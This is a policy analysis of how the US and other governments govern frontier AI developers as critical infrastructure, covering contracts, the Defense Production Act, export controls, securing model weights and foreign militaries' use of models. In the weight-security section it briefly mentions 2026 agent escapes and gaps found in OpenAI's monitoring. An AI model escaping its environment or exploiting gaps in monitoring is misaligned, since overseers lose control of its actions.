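Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to create a 17th critical infrastructure sector for AI, including chips and data centres, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be designated critical infrastructure eventually. But he told CyberScoop that agencies would fight over which of them should lead the sector, as they did when officials tried to create one for space. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have large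 roles in AI policy.

CISA prefers to identify particular systems whose failure would do the most harm, an approach that one of its officials, Andersen, defended in GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. This approach seems a better fit for AI, because a data centre that supports military operations needs far more protection than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Its weakness is that officials may miss a flaw shared by many systems that are each unimportant on their own.

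Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave them a dedicated government team and priority help from security agencies in a crisis. A bill introduced in November 2025 would also require larger data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents. An AI developer doesn't become critical infrastructure merely because its model runs in one of these data centres. The British approach protects a service against power cuts and intruders but doesn't address the risk of a model giving dangerous answers.

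### What protection already exists?

The American government has begun protecting the AI industry without creating an infrastructure sector for it. In April 2026 the White House told agencies to work with companies against foreign campaigns to copy American models by distillation. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

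Physical protection is harder. Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March, and its state media described them as "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told Congress in April that Iran had damaged American data centres in the region with drones and missiles. An enemy can therefore treat AI companies' suppliers as military targets before their own government has decided their legal status.

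### Buying power, the Accord and the Force

The government's mildest way to influence AI developers is to put conditions in its purchasing contracts, but a developer can refuse them and sell to someone else. The 2025 awards, capped at $200 million each, were small compared with the leading developers' commercial revenue. Excluding a supplier can do more damage, particularly if other customers do the same.

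Voluntary agreements reach further because they can cover how a developer behaves towards everyone. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Microsoft, whose cloud services run many AI models.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four promises. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended access to computer systems. It will also have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

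The Accord does not support making these promises law immediately, though Trump has called it "morally binding". According to CNA, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to announce by the end of the month how they would introduce the controls, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If each company writes its own standards, two of them could keep the same promise in very different ways. Writing common standards carries a legal risk, because competition law limits cooperation between rivals. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

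Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Hegseth, and reports that David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

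The Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to report, which makes its report due around 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches.

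Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but the Force discussed no new rules at its first meeting. No budget for the Force seems to be public, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a strategy authorised by Congress. Michael also led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, so developers may hesitate to tell him early about their failures. They would have more reason to report honestly to an official with no part in military contracts.

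Industry will remain the main manager of risk, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force could continue beyond 120 days or pass its functions to an agency.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the main powers the Act gives the government over private companies. The best established is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's orders before those of other customers. For example, if commercial demand left too few servers for military users, a priority order could make a developer handle the military's requests first.

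The president can also require a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper. In principle, officials could try to reserve a data centre's computing capacity in the same way. But the government has barely used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let officials use it.

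Whether the government can require a developer to remove a contractual limit on a model's use is a closer legal question. The government could argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The developer could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell the model to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government, though neither side has an easy case.

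Forcing a company to retrain a model would be harder, because a model with different refusals looks like a new product. Regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's best reply is that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. But courts often want clear wording from Congress before they accept a very broad claim of power. A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training decisions as expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

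In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The case is an imperfect comparison for orders under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while Congress wrote the Act specifically to direct industry. A developer that disputed an order under the Act would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, since disobedience can be a crime.

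Even if the government won in court, it might not get a good model. Retraining a model to remove refusals can also damage useful abilities, and a judge couldn't easily tell whether reluctant engineers had done their best. On the legal and practical evidence, the Act is a strong tool for getting priority access to an existing model but a weak one for changing what it does.

The threat of an order alone may change a company's behaviour. After Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote that the attempt to compel a redesign was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. According to Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped the threat and used the supply-chain designation instead.

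The Act could also protect developers, because it limits companies' liability for following orders issued under it. *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Baker, 2025) argued that Trump should use it against copyright claims, after Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

Rozenshtein wrote in February that Congress had extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026. At least some of its powers seem to have outlasted that date, because the administration was still invoking it in October for a $150 million effort to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) argues that the Act has become a general tool of presidential intervention, based on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The fuel effort supports that criticism, since it uses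 a wartime law to address petrol prices.

### Export controls, equity stakes and nationalisation

Export controls have affected AI developers more than the Production Act has. In June 2026 they took two Anthropic models off the market. They can also disrupt business within the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there may count as an export. Michael said in October that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, so the administration sees them as a way to influence the laboratories as well as to keep technology from adversaries.

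Controls on chips give officials similar discretion over suppliers. According to licensing records, by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company whose sales depend on such decisions has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who make them.

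An equity stake would give the state influence as an owner. In June 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some decisions without owning much of the company, and in August it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. PureSource News carried a report that Trump was interested in discussing stakes in major AI companies, but no such deal seems to have followed. A stake would give the government a financial interest in the release of models that its own agencies are supposed to examine for danger.

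Nationalisation would give the state full control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would become deeply involved in running the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. The president probably could not order a takeover alone. Harry Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading developer. The model weights might be out of date within months, and the government could not force the staff who knew how to improve them to stay.

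### Protecting weights, staff and ownership

If developers are infrastructure, they need to protect their most dangerous models from foreign states as well as ordinary criminals. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, proposed five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
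| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

RAND concluded that Level 5 security was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 5 includes keeping few copies of the weights, isolating machines, tightly limiting who can use them, and checking hardware before it arrives.

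One of these defences is to limit the speed of outgoing data. If a model's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, as those of the open-weight Kimi K3 do, a thief could copy them in about 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second but would need about two weeks at ten megabits per second. Text answers use little bandwidth, so the slower limit need not inconvenience users. A speed limit won't stop a thief who copies different parts from many servers at once, or an employee who carries the weights out on a drive.

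Public evidence about how secure developers are now is poor. Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025 to stop most criminal groups, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Google's February 2025 framework recommended roughly Level 2 security for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, and Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were goals, and both companies may have improved their security since. No frontier developer seems to have published an independent assessment that puts it at Level 4 or 5.

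The agent escapes of 2026, and the weaknesses that outside reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring, give some reason to doubt that AI firms can keep their model weights secure. They don't show that anyone could steal weights, but an intruder could exploit similar gaps. Wider government use makes the weights harder to protect, because each separate network that runs a model needs its own copy.

Requiring staff to hold security clearances would reduce the risk of spies inside a company but could also drive away talent. US clearances normally require citizenship, and the think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Requiring clearances only for staff who can copy model weights or change security controls would drive away fewer people than requiring them for everyone.

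Spies may also approach people who never handle model weights. In October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues say that Huang resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed it to. There seems to be no public finding that Huang passed on secrets. The case shows how quickly the private conduct of a supplier's chief executive can become a national security issue, and that political leaders may intervene before an investigation is over.

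The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already review foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology. State-linked funds from the Gulf have invested in several leading developers, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November lets many more investors buy in. A small shareholder with no inside information poses little danger to a developer's model weights. Officials should worry more about investors who get board seats, technical briefings or a say over where data centres go.

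### State control, a utility or competition?

People who favour closer state control argue that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to protect a militarily important technology. Clayton told CNBC in September that "super intelligence is a national security issue", though he used this to argue against pausing development. A state-run project could share secret intelligence about spies, require costly security and reduce the pressure to release a model before a rival does.

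If a government both built and judged powerful models, nobody independent could stop it from misusing them or hiding failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the current review already lacks the public oversight a democracy needs. Full state ownership would make this problem worse unless Congress and the courts could see much more than they do now.

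Under a utility model, AI companies would stay private but accept duties like those of an electricity supplier. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposed borrowing from utility law. A regulator might require reliable service and fair access, and stop a developer from favouring its own products. A duty to keep serving existing customers would address the danger of a developer suddenly withdrawing its service.

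Utility rules work best when the product changes slowly and customers have only one practical supplier. AI models change every few months. A regulator that approved each price or service could also protect today's leaders from new competitors. Requiring equal access would conflict with limiting dangerous cyber abilities to approved users. Lawmakers could avoid this by guaranteeing continuity of service without requiring developers to sell every ability to everyone.

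Clayton has suggested a lighter approach, comparing AI with aviation, where he said the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). But Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the industry in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to argue that it conflicted with safety.

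Defenders of independent firms point out that competition gives customers an alternative when a model fails or a supplier refuses their terms. Competition also makes it harder for one company, or one administration, to control the technology. The Pentagon's move away from Claude supports the first point.

But competition does little to protect people who aren't customers. If a state steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the developer bears only part of the loss. A rival that spent less on security, meanwhile, may have gained customers by releasing its model sooner.

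Congress could address this weakness without ending competition by placing legal duties on every developer. It could require independent tests of how well developers protect model weights, prompt reports of serious incidents, and notice before a developer withdraws a model from an essential service. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, already includes internal risk controls and independent evaluation. Trahan is reworking it to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both houses from January, but with 56 Senate seats they would still need Republican votes to pass most bills, and more Republican votes to override a veto.

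## How do other governments bring frontier models into defence?

The American government can put conditions in its contracts with frontier developers and control their exports. Most other governments have no frontier developer of their own. They can buy from an American company, pay a domestic company whose models are usually less capable, or run an open-weight model themselves.

A government's risk of losing access to a model depends on who owns the model, who runs the computers it works on, and who can switch it off. A European ministry that uses an American model through an American cloud could lose access because of a decision by the developer, the cloud company or the US government. If the ministry keeps a copy on its own closed network, nobody abroad can switch that copy off, but the developer can still refuse to supply the next version.

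### British defence and its American suppliers

Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are non-binding agreements to look for uses of AI in public services. The government named defence and security among the areas it might explore with OpenAI. Neither agreement is evidence that British forces use Claude or ChatGPT for secret work.

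The Ministry of Defence has made much larger commitments to cloud and software companies. In September 2025, it signed a £400 million contract with Google for a secure cloud. That December, it awarded Palantir a three-year, £240.6 million contract without a competition, as reported in TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*. Palantir's software supports decisions in live operations at several levels of classification.

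Fakti's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts* relays a Financial Times analysis of the decade to March 2026. The ministry paid Palantir $375 million in that time, nearly three times the $128 million in contracts it had published, a total that evidently excludes the new deal. The ministry said it had not considered other offers because only Palantir had enough expertise. If so, Palantir's platform would be hard for Britain to replace, as Maven would be for the Pentagon.

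Asgard, a programme to help British land forces find and strike targets faster, involves more suppliers. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* lists Anduril and Oracle from the US, Helsing from Germany and BT from Britain among the 26 companies chosen in January 2026. The amount each will receive is unclear.

On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first contracts from a £180 million scheme for British AI companies. Arondite won £3.1 million to build software that lets the ministry switch between suppliers' models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword won £2 million to help run leading models on computers in Britain, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Together, the two contracts are worth about 2% of the Palantir deal.

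Arondite's software addresses the problem the Pentagon had when it replaced Claude. But the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* notes that the winners keep the intellectual property they create. The ministry could therefore come to depend on Arondite, though a British supplier is less exposed to pressure from Washington.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

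France's defence ministry signed a framework agreement in December 2025 with Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that trains general-purpose models, some of them open-weight. The agreement covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission. Mistral says it will adapt its models to military data and deploy them on French infrastructure, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*.

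The ministry already had its own platform, GenIAl, which opened in December 2024 and had passed 100,000 users a year later. It runs open-weight models on the ministry's computers for translation, summaries and other office work. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said whether GenIAl will also run the company's proprietary models.

The defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the Mistral agreement. Thierry (2026) interviewed AMIAD's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, for *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, which lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon among the uses of Mistral's technology. KultureGeek's *Le français Mistral AI signe avec le ministère des Armées* adds plans to help analysts tell ships apart by the noise they make. Both articles describe what the ministry wants from the models, but no results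 seem to be public on how often a naval plan is sound or an analyst misidentifies a ship.

French officials are also trying to stop their weapons makers from blocking new AI. A domestic model is of little use in a warship if the company that built the ship's combat system won't let anyone connect it. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to require open architectures, so that the military can add software from start-ups or from AMIAD. Hegseth gave American programme managers a similar order in January.

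### Germany, Helsing and a Google cloud without Google

Helsing, a Munich company that makes military software and drones, announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2025. They planned to develop vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into actions for a machine. Such a model could let a drone operator describe a task instead of steering. Neither company seems to have published a test of a joint model.

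In Helsing's best-known demonstration, its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in 2025. The software relied on an AI trained specifically for air combat, so the demonstration is poor evidence of what Helsing could do with a Mistral model.

Germany has also bought American technology on terms that limit the supplier's control. In May 2025 BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems, chose to run Google's cloud software in its own data centres, with no connection to Google's network. Google therefore can't switch the system off remotely or read what is on it. BWI still needs Google for new versions and security fixes, so a long dispute would leave BWI with ageing software.

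### What does "sovereign" AI secure?

Governments use "sovereign" for anything from a model trained at home to a foreign company's data centre on domestic soil. The French defence ministry claims "une maîtrise souveraine" (sovereign control) of the tools it gets from Mistral, although Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) points to the company's ties with the American chipmaker Nvidia. The classified supercomputer that the French forces have had since September 2025 also depends on foreign technology, since the French company Orange built it with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company.

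Relying on foreign chips is a slower danger than relying on a foreign cloud provider, which can cut off a customer in an afternoon. If Washington banned further chip sales to France, the processors already installed would keep working. Even if 5% of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 86% would still work after three years. The ministry would fall behind because it couldn't buy better chips, but it would have time to look for alternatives.

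Keeping data in the country offers limited protection if an American company controls it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand such data even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. A disconnected system, or one encrypted with keys that only the customer holds, is safer because the supplier has no readable data to hand over.

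European law leaves these choices mostly to national governments. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The Act does apply if an army lends a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, and Mistral still has duties under it for the general-purpose models it sells commercially. But when the French navy uses an adapted model to plan a mission, the Act does not require an outside assessment of whether the plans are reliable.

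### The Chinese army and domestic models

China has several developers close to the frontier, and its army has shown interest in their models. On 10 July 2026 a military purchasing notice specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a network where staff practise attack and defence. In earlier notices, military buyers sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network (October 2024) and servers able to run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system (January 2026).

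Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these records, which two committees of the US House of Representatives collected. The committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but could not say what anyone discussed.

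The Chinese state has broad power over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources when it mobilises for defence. A Chinese developer that objected to a military use would have little hope of winning in court the way Anthropic did in California. It would also probably not criticise the army in public, so the lack of visible disputes is no evidence that Chinese developers all agree with their government.

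The army may not need these powers to get a model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all publish weights, so a unit can download a model and adapt it without telling the developer. A purchasing notice that names DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the company works with the army. The army would need a developer's help to get unreleased models or advice from its engineers. The visits to Zhipu could have been about either of these or something else.

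Three researchers at Georgetown University read thousands of public purchasing requests that China's army issued over three years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that they found projects on drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence, faked videos and decision support. Many had short development times, which suggests that the army is trying many cheap experiments. The requests are better evidence of the range of the army's interests than of what works, because they describe products that don't exist yet. The most sensitive projects may also never appear in public notices.

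Chinese military researchers have used American models too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found examples among them. A Ukrainian summary of the findings, Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, describes how researchers at Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber operations, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write short descriptions of computer code. They then used these descriptions to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Another group used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media.

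Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China, but these researchers still obtained the model's outputs. Both American models are years old, though, and a distilled model usually learns only part of what the original can do. None of this evidence shows how well the Chinese army's systems perform, because the papers report the researchers' own tests and the army publishes no results from operations.

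### Israel and Microsoft's limit

Israel's military relied heavily on American companies during the war in Gaza. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the military used nearly 200 times as much AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 as in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. This increase is hard to interpret without the starting amount, and "AI" here includes services such as translation. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft therefore controlled this access even though OpenAI had trained the models.

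In May 2025 Microsoft announced that reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft responded that its standard terms forbid this use and hired a law firm to investigate (Microsoft, 2025).

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting parts of a report in The Guardian, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* acknowledges that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

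Microsoft was able to enforce its terms against a foreign intelligence unit because the unit's data and AI services ran on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic, by contrast, had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. But Microsoft did not know what the unit was doing with the data it hosted. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the investigators examined bills, emails and other business records, but not the ministry's files. They therefore could not establish what the unit stored or whether officers used it to choose targets.

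The effect on surveillance may have been small. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the unit, known as Unit 8200, planned to move its data to Amazon, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian. Microsoft also kept supplying the ministry with other software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

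Google and Amazon had accepted stricter terms from Israel when they won Nimbus, a $1.2 billion government cloud contract, in 2021. An investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners, based on leaked documents and republished by The Wire, found that the contract barred the companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if it broke their usual terms. The contract also reportedly required them to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations.

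A small country can therefore get strong protection from a supplier if the contract is valuable enough and suppliers compete for it. The same clause removes a safeguard for people under surveillance, who have no part in the negotiation. Microsoft has since promised tighter checks before it signs national-security contracts. Refusing is easiest at that stage, but the checks depend on what the customer chooses to disclose.

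Microsoft's relations with the ministry have suffered. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May 2026, after an inquiry into whether the office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and reportedly wants a smaller contract with Microsoft. Suppliers that enforce their usage limits abroad can expect to lose business to competitors that have promised not to.

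### Cyber partnerships with American allies

OpenAI has offered its cyber models to allied governments mainly for defence. South Korea joined its government access programme alongside Japan in May 2026, after the United States and Canada. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push* reports that the plan covers private companies as well as public agencies. By July, OpenAI also listed Germany and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among its partners, according to Broadband Breakfast.

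South Korea had no place in Anthropic's Project Glasswing when it joined OpenAI's global security coalition, so it helped to have two American developers to approach. Yet Youm Heung-youl, a South Korean security professor, argued that the country should also consider building its own security model (quoted in Dong-Ilbo's *오픈AI 글로벌 보안 연합체에 한국 참여…“세계 4개국 뿐”* (2026)). OpenAI decides which governments it trusts, and the American government can restrict what OpenAI exports.

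The European results are among the better evidence that such access is useful. ENISA found four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and all four now have fixes. In a wider review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed about 84 (95%) of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports these figures, although the review also used other developers' models. The percentage excludes reports that maintainers had not assessed and flaws the models missed. Poland's cyber response team found six more flaws in MikroTik router software and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

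NATO's partnership with OpenAI, announced on 17 November, has so far produced mostly usage figures. The alliance has processed up to 300 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) in a month. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* lists checking software and investigating suspicious activity among the tasks. The head of NATO's communications agency said usage data would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. To compare suppliers properly, the agency would also need to know how many flaws each model found per euro and how many it missed.

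### Which arrangement best protects a country without its own frontier developer?

Each arrangement trades capability against control:

| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who hosts it | Who can stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Foreign developer | Developer or its cloud supplier | Developer, cloud supplier or foreign government | Sudden loss of access; sensitive data leave the country |
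| Foreign model on a closed national network | Foreign developer | Customer | Nobody remotely; developer can withhold updates | Licence, hardware and staff |
| Domestic developer's model on national machines | Domestic company | Customer | National authorities; the company can withhold updates | Years of funding for a model that may be weaker |
| Open-weight model on national machines | Original developer, under a public licence | Customer | Only the customer | Hardware, staff and testing; adversaries have the same weights |

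A copy of a model on the country's own machines is the best protection for work that has to continue during a dispute with an ally. The model doesn't have to be domestic. The 64 AI chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $2.2 million at $35,000 each, before servers, power and staff. A country would need several sets for different security levels and for backup, but even a small defence ministry could afford them. Training a frontier model costs far more, and a country has to keep paying to train new ones.

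In cyber defence, control over a model may not make up for weaker performance. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, during which attackers may have the better model. A country without a frontier developer should therefore use foreign services such as Daybreak to search for flaws, especially in code that is already public, and keep its own model ready for secret planning and intelligence work. If it lost the foreign service, it would find fewer new flaws but keep the fixes it had already installed.

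The Pentagon found when it replaced Claude that a second model is of little use until staff have connected and tested it. Smaller allies could share that work by testing models together and keeping common copies, though they would have to agree who gets priority in a crisis.

A contract can reduce the remaining risk by giving the customer several months' notice before a service ends and the right to keep using any copy of the model it already has. But a contract with OpenAI or Google doesn't bind the American government, which can still block exports, as it did with Anthropic's in June. A ministry that wants to run a foreign model on its own network should therefore get a copy before it needs one.
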